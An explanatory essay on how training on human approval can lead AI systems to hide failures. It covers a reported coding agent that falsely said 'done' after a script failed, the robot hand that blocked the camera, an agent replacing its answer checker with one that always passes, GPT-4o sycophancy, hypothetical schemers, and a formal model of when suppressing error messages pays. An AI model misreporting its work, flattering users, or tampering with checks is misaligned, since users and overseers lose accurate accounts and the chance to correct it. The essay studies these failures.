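# Undetected proxy failure and passive deception in AI systems that do not resist

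## How AI systems are trained on human approval and how failures go unseen

Developers of chatbots and coding assistants can rarely write down exactly what they want a system to do, so they train it partly on whether people like what it does. This usually works well, but a known weakness is that people can approve of failed work if the failure doesn't show. After enough of this training, a system may come to hide its failures, even though it plans nothing and opposes no one. Researchers disagree about whether to call this deception and how dangerous it is.

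*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a small case of an unreported failure. The essay draws mostly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. Its author asked an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use software by itself) to set up some new development machines with an existing script. The script failed and printed errors, but the agent left them out and reported that the task was done. The author discovered the failure only when trying to use the machines. When asked, the agent readily acknowledged that the script had failed.

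The agent failed at least in the sense that the machines did not work, whoever wrote the script. Whether it also deceived the user is harder to say. Its report was false and misled the user, and the evidence against it was in the record of the agent's own session, so it looks like a lie. But the agent's frank answer afterwards shows less than it seems to. A language model produces each reply from the text it is given, and a pointed question about the script steers it to the error messages in a way that the original request did not. The answer therefore shows that the information was available, but not that it played any part in producing the word "done". Redwood Research leaves much the same question open for agents that abandon a task halfway, and suspects habits left over from training more than any deliberate aim.

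The case is not isolated. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports they checked. How training could produce this habit depends on what it rewards.

### Training on comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions that earned more. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but no one has a formula for a helpful answer or a graceful backflip. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's judgments instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this could work with modern neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robots.

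The procedure begins with a person watching two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long. The person picks the better clip, or marks the two as equal or impossible to compare. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average.

A second neural network, the reward model, then learns to predict those choices. It assigns each clip a total reward $r$, and the totals turn into a prediction by a formula closely related to chess ratings:

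$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If two clips have the same total reward, the model predicts that people are equally likely to pick either one. If clip A leads by one point, the model predicts about a 73% chance that people will pick it, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting the rewards until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Adding ten points to every clip would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between totals.

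Finally, ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the acting system, called the policy, towards behaviour with a high predicted reward. These steps all run at the same time, so people keep comparing new behaviour as the policy changes. The reward model makes the scheme affordable, since paying people to score every moment of practice would cost too much. In OpenAI's 2017 announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences*, a simulated robot learns a backflip from about 900 comparisons. These took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practised for roughly 70 simulated hours.

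Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied this method to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. They hired 40 contractors, trained the model on about 13,000 prompts with human-written answers, and then had the contractors rank competing outputs for 33,000 prompts. They fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained the language model against it on 31,000 prompts without human labels. Contractors preferred the resulting model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. The new model also made things up about half as often (21% against 41%) on tasks where the prompt contained every fact it needed. Any account of how approval training goes wrong has to be consistent with this case, in which training on approval made a model more truthful.

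Ouyang and colleagues were careful to say that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to broader "human values."

### Where the proxy enters

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. RLHF uses two proxies. The rater's approval stands in for good work, and the reward model's prediction stands in for the rater's approval.

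The reward model's predictions can drift away from people's actual approval when it has to guess. DeepMind (2017), OpenAI's partner in the original project, reported that if people stopped giving feedback early in training, the reward model could overrate situations that no one had judged. In one recording, an agent playing a ball game keeps hitting the ball back and forth instead of winning or losing the point. More feedback is an obvious and good remedy.

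More feedback of the same kind does not narrow the gap between approval and good work. Suppose a rater judges the machine-setup job by reading the agent's final message. "Done" reads the same whether the setup succeeded or failed, so the rater has no basis for marking the two cases differently. The reward model then learns one score for both, and training cannot favour the true message. An honest message about errors will probably look worse than either. A wary rater might mark down every bare "done", but this would also penalise the true ones.

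In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) build their theory of the problem around nearly the same example. Their imaginary assistant installs software and can send error messages where the user never sees them. If the user takes a log without errors as a sign that the installation went well, training favours hiding the errors.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that raters answer at random a tenth of the time. Random mistakes average out over enough comparisons, but when every rater makes the same mistake for the same reason, the reward model fits that mistake as closely as it fits a real preference.

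Developers can also train coding agents on automatic checks, such as whether the code passes its tests. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from RLHF because it needs no human rater. The tests are still a proxy, because they check the code but not what the agent says about it. Yang and colleagues warn that if an automated grader judges the agent's account and accepts claims of success without checking them, training rewards the agent for reporting success rather than for doing the work.

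### The robot hand

In the standard example, from the 2017 project, OpenAI's team trained a simulated robot to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

The hand probably learned this through ordinary training. The raters watched on a flat screen and had little sense of depth. Early on, the hand presumably passed in front of the ball, and that clip looked more like a grasp than a clip of the hand off to one side. Raters preferred it, the reward model raised its score, and the policy shifted toward that behavior. Blocking the view was much easier than grasping the ball, which takes precise control, and it earned just as much reward.

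The policy didn't need a concept of an audience to do this. It turned observations of a simulated world into movements, and people influenced it only through the reward. Even so, OpenAI's announcement says that such policies "trick the evaluators". The survey *AI Deception* (2023) also counts the case as deception, but acknowledges that the behavior arose from the structure of the training, without any awareness of the evaluator.

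OpenAI fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth, and the system did not resist the change.

### Proxy failure, reward hacking, sycophancy and scheming

Proxy failure is the broadest of these terms. It means that a system scores well on the proxy while doing badly at the real task, and it goes undetected when the people in charge do not notice, whatever the reason. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, proposed the label for a pattern that economists know as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials trying to reduce the rat population paid a bounty for each tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, live rats without tails appeared around the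 city, and some people began breeding rats for the money. These people knew what they were doing, but John and colleagues argue that selection or reinforcement on an imperfect measure creates the same pressure even without intention or awareness.

Optimizing a proxy does not always cause harm, though. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth describes a toy case in which value is happiness plus beauty, resources are limited, and people can measure only happiness. Maximizing the proxy puts all the resources into happiness and reduces beauty to its lowest possible level, zero. Total value falls from 6 to about 4.25 if people start with three units of each, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if they start with two. Whatever the proxy omits falls to its minimum, and whether anyone ends up worse off depends on where they started and how low that minimum is. In RLHF, one of the things the proxy omits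 is candour about errors that raters can't see.

Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the designers did not want. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) extend the term to any behaviour that satisfies an evaluation signal without completing the intended task, whether during training or outside it. In one example, an agent working on a number puzzle has access to the file that checks its answer, and it replaces the check with one that always passes. They also classify sycophancy and deception as reward hacking, so the labels overlap in practice.

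Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's finding that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

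The evidence is mixed on whether training on human approval teaches AI systems to flatter. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of one preference dataset in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of what people preferred. But it also cites evidence of sycophancy in models not yet trained on human preferences, and a failed attempt to reproduce that result on OpenAI's models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that, across three datasets, preferred answers were only somewhat more validating than the alternatives on average, and that the largest gaps often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

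Some of the confusion is about what to count. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) includes separate benchmarks for how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it echoes the user's opinions on subjects like politics, and how far it protects the user's self-image. A model that abandons a correct answer has replaced it with a false one, but a model that echoes a political opinion may not have said anything false.

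A schemer, by contrast, has goals that its overseers would object to, and it strategically hides them in order to pursue them later. In the usual hypothetical example, a system persuades people that it shares their aims while it plans a takeover. A capable schemer running the setup script would have had good reason to report the errors at once, because a reputation for candour would matter more to it than one botched job. Redwood Research does not attribute the overselling it describes to coherent misaligned goals, but it warns that the training behind the overselling could also produce schemers.

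### Two open questions

Undetected failure is hard to distinguish from deception. We would expect the agent's false "done" both from a system that had merely learned which messages score well and from one that left out the errors because of their effect on the reader. Some definitions of deception require only a pattern of causing false beliefs, while others require intent. Experiments can't easily settle the matter either. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples such tests need, which must be confidently labeled as deceptive or honest.

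The other question is whether "it does not resist" is a clear thing to say of a system whose failures stay hidden, and if it is, how much it should reassure anyone. Neither the hand nor the agent resisted correction. The hand's trick stopped working when OpenAI changed the picture, and the agent admitted what it had done when its user asked. But to correct a system, people have to notice a failure, find its cause, decide to act and change the system. If the failure stays hidden, they never begin, even if the system would not resist any of these steps. This is a problem for some arguments about AI risk, which place the gravest danger in systems that fight correction and treat other faults as ones that people can fix as they come up.

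## What counts as deception when nothing is intended

Philosophers have mostly defined deception with people in mind, and people have intentions. An AI system may have none, or none that anyone can establish. Some researchers therefore define deception without intention, by how a false signal benefits its sender, whether it contradicts something inside the system, or how it affects the audience. Others give no formal definition. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that this was true of 39% of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games.

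The definitions agree about a planned betrayal and come apart on the sort of behaviour that approval training produces. Five cases show where:

- An honest error: a language model has picked up from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji. There isn't one, but the model tells a user that there is and links to a forum post.
- A stuck gauge: a car's fuel gauge jams at "full", and the driver runs out of petrol.
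- A flattering reviewer: a chatbot praises a weak draft because praise earned higher ratings in training.
- An agent that omits an error message: a script fails, and the agent that ran it reports "done".
- A schemer: a model whose goals its overseers would reject tells them that it shares theirs, so that they will deploy it.

The seahorse comes from *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Thormann, 2026). The agent is the one that set up the development machines.

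### Intention

James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deceiving someone as intentionally causing them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A failed attempt doesn't count, because the person must end up with the false belief. People can deceive by almost any means, including a packed suitcase, a police uniform or a true sentence. Mahon's example of a true sentence is Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship", which invited people to conclude that there never had been one.

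The philosopher Thomas Carson loosens the last condition of the traditional definition, requiring only that the deceiver does not believe the claim is true. Suppose Michael persuades Gertrude that a bridge is safe when he has no idea what state it is in, and it happens to be dangerous. He deceives her on Carson's definition but not on the traditional one. This matters for language models, which may well produce claims without holding any view about them. Carson still requires intention, though, and Michael does intend to make Gertrude believe the bridge is safe.

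Ward and colleagues (2023) tried to make a definition of this kind precise enough to apply to machines. According to Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, they start from something close to Carson's wording and translate it into structural causal games. These are diagrams of causes and effects in which some variables are agents' choices and others are their payoffs, so one can ask what an agent would have done if part of the diagram had been different.

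Tarsney thinks their definition requires a mental state, since anyone who applies it has to attribute intentions and beliefs to the system. But a causal game contains no thoughts or feelings, so an intention in it has to consist of choices, payoffs and what would have happened otherwise. For instance, one could ask whether the system would still send the false message if the listener's belief made no difference to its payoff. This requires much less than a conscious plan, although it still requires more than causing a false belief.

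Thormann weakens the requirement differently, by replacing beliefs and desires with any internal states that play a similar role. One kind of state tracks how things are, and the other pushes behaviour towards some outcome. A thermostat has both, because its measured temperature and its target temperature together switch the heating on. But it can't deceive anyone, because Thormann's "strategic deception" also requires states that track what someone else believes. A strategic deceiver represents a claim as false, has a state that pushes its behaviour towards getting another agent to believe the claim, and represents that behaviour as a way to bring this about.

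The main objection to requiring intention is that it excuses too much. Tarsney imagines a political campaign that uses a language model to write individual messages to voters. Some of the messages are false, but nobody on the staff knew or intended this, and the model has no intentions that anyone could prove. On the traditional definition, nobody has deceived the voters, however many were misled. Philosophers who require intention can reply that the campaign still "misled" voters, the word they use for such cases, and that misleading people can also be wrong. The dispute is partly about terminology, but Tarsney points out that laws on matters such as fraud also rely on mental states, so the definition has legal consequences.

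### Benefit to the sender

Biologists had much the same problem with animals. An opossum that plays dead fools predators, presumably without thinking about what predators believe. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), by Kenton and colleagues, borrows a definition from the biologists Searcy and Nowicki, on which a signal is deceptive if:

1. a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller;
2. the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and that would be appropriate if Y meant X; and
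3. X is not the case.

For the opossum, Y is the limp body and X is that the animal is dead. The predator leaves, which would make sense if X were true, and this saves the opossum's life.

Kenton and colleagues extend Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception so that withholding a signal can count. Searcy and Nowicki had left silence out because biologists mostly call it deceptive when animals cooperate, and most studies of animal signals concern fights or mating. People want AI systems to cooperate with them, so that reason for leaving silence out doesn't carry over to AI.

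Kenton and colleagues use benefit to the system to separate deception from error, so an untrue signal that gains the system nothing is a mistake. The benefit can be a higher training reward, or progress towards whatever goal the system's behaviour suggests in situations unlike its training. They draw the line there because developers decide what training rewards and can hope to remove the benefit of deception, while errors have too many causes to eliminate.

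The 2023 survey *AI Deception*, by Park, Goldstein and colleagues, defines deception more loosely, as systematically producing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. Its examples include sycophancy, and Park and colleagues state that the systems need not literally have beliefs or goals.

A larger 2025 survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues, also titled *AI Deception*, defines deception formally. At time $t$ a signaller sends a signal $Y_t$, and the receiver forms a belief $X_t$ and takes an action $A_t$. The signal is deceptive if $A_t$ actually or potentially benefits the signaller, $A_t$ is a rational response to $X_t$ (allowing for the receiver's limits), and $X_t$ does not match the signaller's own belief.

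As Chen and colleagues say, the definition does not presuppose intentions, but its last condition oddly depends on beliefs. They allow $X_t$ to be true, so a system with a false belief could deceive someone by leading them to believe something true. Elsewhere they write simply of false beliefs. The two versions give different results for the seahorse, because a user who believes the model ends up agreeing with it, and the formal condition then fails whatever the model gains.

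The main objection to this family of definitions is that it counts any error that benefits the system as deception. If a model invents a reference and the user happens to find it impressive and rates the answer highly, all three of Searcy and Nowicki's conditions hold, even though the model benefited only by luck. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases by looking for a pattern: the falsehood becomes more likely as its benefit rises, it recurs in similar situations, and experiments show that it changes what the receiver believes and does. The philosopher Leonard Dung, whose definition Thormann quotes, requires that the behaviour occur *because* the false beliefs serve the system's goals. Dung uses "goals" to mean whatever goals it is useful to ascribe to a system when predicting its behaviour.

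That "because" allows for a case between a mistake and a plot, in which a system systematically, but without planning to, leaves people with false beliefs because training rewarded those beliefs. Passive deception is a reasonable name for this, although Smith and colleagues use the phrase for something simpler, camouflage such as a stick insect's. Their nearest category is conditioned deception, as when a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened.

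### A contradiction inside the system

Nobody can see a model's intentions, and one response is to examine its internal activity. Researchers feed a language model many statements, some true and some false, and record the activity in its middle layers. Then they train a second, smaller model, called a probe, to classify the statements as true or false from that activity. If the probe works, they can run it while the model answers a question, and an answer that contradicts the probe's reading looks like a lie. Smith and colleagues discuss work that defines lying this way, as a model stating something it believes to be false, which avoids the need to show deceptive intent.

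Identifying a system's beliefs is difficult. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recount the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism that early probes generalised badly, and that even a pattern that carries reliable information about truth is not a belief unless the system uses it. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for belief-like states, which should be mostly accurate where the model is competent, cohere with one another, look similar across subjects, and affect what the model says. If these criteria aren't met, a probe could have found something that merely accompanies truth in the training text, such as whether a statement is socially acceptable.

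What a probe detects can also depend on which layers it reads. In an experiment that Thormann discusses, researchers told models to lie, and in the final layers the models represented true statements the way they normally represent false ones, and vice versa. When the researchers inserted activity patterns from honest answers, the models answered honestly, so the swapped patterns had helped to produce the lies. But a probe that read only the final layers might find no contradiction between those patterns and the models' answers.

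Smith and colleagues found that a prompt sometimes appears to change what a model believes, so a model may be answering honestly even when it contradicts an answer it gave elsewhere.

Comparing statements with beliefs would miss some deception even with perfect access to the beliefs, because a statement can deceive without being false. In Tarsney's example, a politician says that some people may have to pay higher taxes, knowing that everyone will. The statement is misleading, but it doesn't contradict what the politician believes.

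### The effect on the audience

Tarsney's own proposal defines deception without reference to anything inside the system. A statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs about that question further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. In these conditions, she has all the available information relevant to the question and has had enough time to think about it, given its difficulty.

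Suppose someone gives a claim a 50% chance of being true and would settle on 60% after going through everything. A statement that moves them down to 40% is deceptive. A statement that moves them up to 90% is also deceptive, because it leaves them 30 points from 60% when they started only 10 points away.

Tarsney leaves out motives because the danger doesn't depend on them. A system that can talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. Tarsney also deliberately uses the addressee's own standard. Otherwise, an AI system that hid evidence about a vaccine's side effects to lead people to the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe would not count as deceptive. Tarsney does not want developers or regulators deciding which beliefs people should arrive at.

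This only works if people can agree on the ideal. Tarsney's is deliberately modest and does not assume that people reason well. A person might still reject vaccines after reading everything. If a system truthfully tells her that vaccines are generally safe and she comes to believe it, the system has moved her away from the belief she would endorse, so its true statement counts as deceptive. A more demanding ideal would avoid this result, but someone would have to choose it, which brings back the paternalism. Tarsney also estimates that testing a single model this way would take at least thousands of hours of human work, so other AI systems would have to do part of the checking.

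### The five cases compared

| Case | Intention | Benefit to the sender | Internal contradiction | Effect on the audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | No | Only if the error pays | No | Yes |
| Stuck gauge | No | No, unless staying in service is a benefit | No | Yes, if other evidence shows the fuel level |
| Flattering reviewer | Only if it praises in order to be believed | Yes | Only if it represents the flaws | Yes |
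| Agent that omits an error | Only if it left the error out in order to mislead | Yes, if training rewarded such reports | Only if it represented the failure as it wrote | Yes, if the session log counts as available |
| Schemer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |

The definitions in the table disagree about the honest error because Tarsney's considers only the effect on the user, who ends up wrong about the emoji. Thormann considers this a defect and gives a human parallel. Mary's phone shows the wrong date, and she uses it to convince John that Monday is Tuesday, but few people would say that she deceived him.

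The benefit column depends on whether the model benefits from the error, and Thormann argues that it easily could. If users like answers with sources, and training rewards what users like, then a convincing link to a mistaken forum post serves the model's goal. Dung's "because" may not exclude this case, since the model cites sources because they convince. A fair reply is that training rewarded convincing sources in general, and a correct answer with a good source would presumably have scored just as well, so the falsity of the belief added nothing to the reward. Passive deception should require that causing the false belief brings more reward than causing a true one would have in the same situation.

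The gauge has no aims and normally gains nothing. But suppose a garage replaces fuel gauges whenever drivers complain about low readings. Over the years, gauges stuck at "full" would outlast accurate ones because drivers believed them. If staying in service is a benefit, these gauges meet Searcy and Nowicki's conditions, absurd as it sounds to call a gauge a deceiver. The garage has a real problem that an ordinary stuck gauge doesn't present, because its repair policy favours false reassurance and will keep doing so although nobody wants it. Approval training can work in the same way.

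If a gauge's needle jams at "full" while the float inside the tank sinks to the bottom, the gauge contains something like a contradiction. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, this is not a lie because the float no longer affects the needle. When someone lies, their knowledge of the truth helps determine what they say instead.

Whether the reviewer's flattery counts as intended depends on whether "the system" means the finished network alone or also the process that shapes it. If the author's satisfaction stopped affecting the chatbot's reward, the finished network would keep flattering, because its training is over and the habit is fixed. Its flattery therefore looks unintended. But a new model trained under the changed reward probably wouldn't pick up the habit, so the flattery looks intended if the system includes the training process. For much sycophancy, Thormann favours the simpler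 reading that contradicting users led to bad ratings and no state in the model aims at a false belief. Whether there is an internal contradiction depends on whether the chatbot represents the draft's flaws at all, which experiments would have to test.

The agent's later admission doesn't show whether it represented the failure when it wrote "done". The last column raises a different problem, because Tarsney uses "available" information to mean information available to humanity as a whole, such as what is on the public internet. Read strictly, that definition excludes a private log, and a user who had read everything public would know no more about the script than before. It seems natural to extend the definition to records that the user could open. To cover the gauge, we would similarly have to count a dial's reading as a statement and the car's mileage as available information.

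No such extension fully covers the schemer. If it has hidden its goals so well that no record reveals them, a careful person with all the available information might trust it too. Its reassurances would then move people's beliefs little, if at all, from what they would be under semi-ideal conditions. The audience standard is therefore weakest where concealment is best, which is a problem for anyone who wants to apply it to undetected failures. Probes can also miss a schemer that admits its small errors to build trust, because it is deceiving with true statements.

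### Letting a false belief stand

The agent wrote "done" and left out the errors. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan (1977) distinguished causing a false belief from letting one stand. In the usual form of deception, someone acquires a false belief. But a deceiver can also keep an existing false belief going, or stand by while another person forms one. If the agent's user had assumed all along that the script would work, writing "done" confirmed that belief and leaving out the errors let it continue.

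Mahon holds that nobody can lie by omission, because lying requires a statement, but that people can deceive by staying silent. Joseph Ellin, quoted on the page *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts deliberately withholding information as deception when it leads someone to a false conclusion. Ellin also thinks deception can be inadvertent, and Mahon lists Chisholm and Feehan among the philosophers who agree.

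Suppose the agent had written nothing. Under the intention definition, silence would be deceptive only if it served a purpose. Kenton and colleagues' added clause covers silence that benefits the agent. A definition based on contradiction doesn't cover silence, because silence alone doesn't contradict any internal state. Tarsney's definition covers only statements, though statements can mislead by omission.

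Not every omission can count as deception, since any report leaves out almost everything. This omission matters because the user had asked for working machines and could reasonably expect to hear that they didn't work. Similarly, if the gauge sticks just after a fill-up, it doesn't create a false belief. The driver correctly believes that the tank is full, but the gauge doesn't correct that belief as the fuel runs down.

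### Indifference to truth

Some of these cases may fit better under what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", which is speech made without regard for whether it is true. Liars keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, while bullshitters care only about the effect of what they say and will use a true sentence as readily as a false one. Hicks and colleagues (2024) apply the term to language models. A chatbot that praises every draft, good or bad, seems a fair example, and so does an agent that ends every job with "done".

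Chen and colleagues distinguish deception from bullshit by whether the false beliefs reliably produce a gain. In bullshit, any gain is incidental. They concede that the two overlap when a model's indifference to truth consistently makes its answers more engaging and this affects whether the developer deploys it. The overlap could be large after approval training, because the gain is why the habit exists. The same compliment can be both, since "bullshit" describes how a statement relates to the truth and "passive deception" describes why a system keeps making such statements.

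Indifference is also easier to test for than intention. Researchers can give the chatbot drafts of different quality and see whether its praise changes. If it doesn't, the flaws aren't affecting the output. If the chatbot praises bad drafts but avoids their particular flaws, something in it is responding to those flaws.

Another kind of test keeps the truth fixed and changes the audience. Smith and colleagues suggest watching whether the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it does, the whine is probably a conditioned habit. For a language model, researchers can vary what the prompt reveals about the user's knowledge. If the model's answers changed in response, the result would be harder to interpret, because training can also teach a model to respond to signs of scepticism.

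### Reading motives into behaviour

Researchers have been badly wrong about minds before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and many people took this for creative language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a string of requests for an orange with almost no grammar. The chimpanzees may have learned only that a lot of signing brought treats, which the paper compares to reward hacking.

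Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in work on AI, where researchers rely too much on anecdotes, often lack control conditions, and use words like "pretend" and "willing" that imply more than the evidence shows. One of their examples resembles the case of the omitted error message. In a role-play, experimenters told a model to write positive comments about an electric car company's research. Then they told it that the company was being audited and asked it to report any unethical requests. It didn't mention the comments, and the experimenters called this spontaneous deception. Summerfield and colleagues object that this confuses leaving something out with doing something, and that the model may never have classed the request as unethical.

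They want researchers to rule out more mundane explanations, such as habit in the case of the agent's "done", before concluding that an AI system is scheming. They do not conclude that AI systems can't scheme. The warning applies most to the intention column and to claims about what a model "knows", and less to claims about incentives. Whether training rewards a false belief more than the truth depends on raters and scores, so researchers can answer that question without settling what the model wants. For example, Lang and colleagues' term "deceptive inflation" refers to how far evaluators overestimate a system and how highly they score it, not to its motives.

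## A mathematical model of how approval training rewards concealment

Whether training rewards a false impression depends on what the evaluator believes and how those beliefs turn into scores. Lang and colleagues build a theory of this by changing one assumption in the standard account of RLHF. They assume the evaluator sees only part of what the system did, rather than all of it.

### Real value and apparent value

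In the model, a job is a sequence of states, written $\vec{s}$, such as "drivers installed" followed by "second package failed". Each state has a reward, which measures how much the evaluator would care about it if they knew. The rewards add up to the return, $G(\vec{s})$, which is what the job was really worth. An agent's policy, $\pi$, makes some sequences more likely than others, and the policy's true value is its average return:

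$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s} \sim \pi}\left[G(\vec{s})\right]$$

The evaluator sees only an observation of the job, $O(\vec{s})$, such as a log file, and several sequences can leave the same log. So the evaluator forms a belief, $B$, which gives a probability to each sequence that might have produced the log, and judges the job by its average return across those possibilities:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}'} B(\vec{s}' \mid O(\vec{s}))\, G(\vec{s}')$$

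$G_{\text{obs}}$ is what the job appears to be worth, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ is its average under a policy $\pi$. The evaluator has the same values in both formulas, so $J$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ differ only because the evaluator is wrong or unsure about what happened.

Standard RLHF maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$. The comparison formula from the first section turns a difference in value into a probability, so a one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred. With unlimited comparisons, the algorithm can invert the formula and infer a one-point lead from a 73% preference. But the evaluator compared how the two jobs looked, while the algorithm assumes the evaluator saw both in full, so it attributes the whole lead to what actually happened. The return it learns is therefore $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

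This derivation requires that the same job always leaves the same log. It also assumes that people choose each option exactly as often as the formula predicts, which lets the algorithm infer precisely how strongly they prefer one option to another. Scott Emmons, one of Lang's co-authors, agrees in *33* (Filan, 2024), an episode of the podcast AXRP, that this second assumption is generous. The problem appears even with that assumption. It also appears in direct preference optimization, a popular alternative to RLHF that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

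### Two ways to look better

Lang and colleagues measure separately how much an evaluator overrates a job and how much the evaluator underrates it. The overestimation error, $E^+$, is the amount by which a job's apparent value exceeds its real value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error, $E^-$, is the amount by which the apparent value falls below the real value, or zero if it doesn't. A job that is worth 3 points but looks worth 5 has $E^+ = 2$ and $E^- = 0$.

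A bar over either symbol means its average over the jobs that a policy produces.

A policy can raise its apparent value by increasing the overestimation error or by reducing the underestimation error. Emmons illustrates both with childhood memories of having to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch made the house look cleaner than it was. Carrying the broom through the living room, where his parents were watching television, gave them a more accurate idea of the work he was doing, but this route took longer and they didn't want to watch him work.

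The formal versions compare a policy $\pi$ with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Deceptive inflation means that

$$\overline{E}^+(\pi) > \overline{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

so the evaluator overestimates more and also gives a higher score. Overjustification means that

$$\overline{E}^-(\pi) < \overline{E}^-(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

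so the evaluator underestimates less, but the work is worse.

The main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that a given job always leaves the same log. It compares a truly optimal policy $\pi^*$ that doesn't maximize $J_{\text{obs}}$ with a policy $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ that maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$ but isn't truly optimal. The second policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the first.

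The proof is short. On any one job, at most one of the two errors is above zero, so $E^+ - E^-$ is always just $G_{\text{obs}} - G$. Averaging over a policy's jobs gives

$$\overline{E}^+(\pi) - \overline{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

Going from $\pi^*$ to $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so both sides of the equation increase. For the left-hand side to increase, overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. If overestimation rises, the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ meets the other condition for deceptive inflation. If underestimation falls, the lower $J$ meets the other condition for overjustification.

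Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as a single inequality. If the policy that wins training is three points worse than the best one, the evaluator's net overestimate must be at least three points higher for the winner than for the best policy. The inequality doesn't show how much of that error came from hiding failures and how much from advertising successes, which is the part that matters for deception.

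### The installation example

Lang's main example is an agent that installs software. It first installs graphics drivers, which always works and earns 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on the graphics chip. This succeeds with probability $p$ and earns 10 more points, while failure loses 5, perhaps because it breaks something. The agent can also add a few characters to the command that throw away error messages. A successful installation prints the same message either way. A hidden failure loses an extra $r$ points, to reflect how much the user minds the hiding.

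The evaluator reads the log. A success message means the job was worth 11 points, and an error message means it was worth −4. If the log doesn't mention CUDA at all, the agent either skipped it, which makes the job worth 1, or failed and hid the failure, which makes it worth $-4-r$. Call the evaluator's suspicion of a hidden failure $p_{\text{hide}}$. The silent log then looks worth

$$(1 - p_{\text{hide}}) \cdot 1 + p_{\text{hide}}(-4 - r) = 1 - p_{\text{hide}}(5 + r).$$

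An open attempt and a suppressed one differ only when the installation fails. The open failure scores −4 and the suppressed one scores whatever a silent log looks worth. So suppression pays when $1 - p_{\text{hide}}(5+r) > -4$, which rearranges to

$$p_{\text{hide}} < \frac{5}{5 + r}.$$

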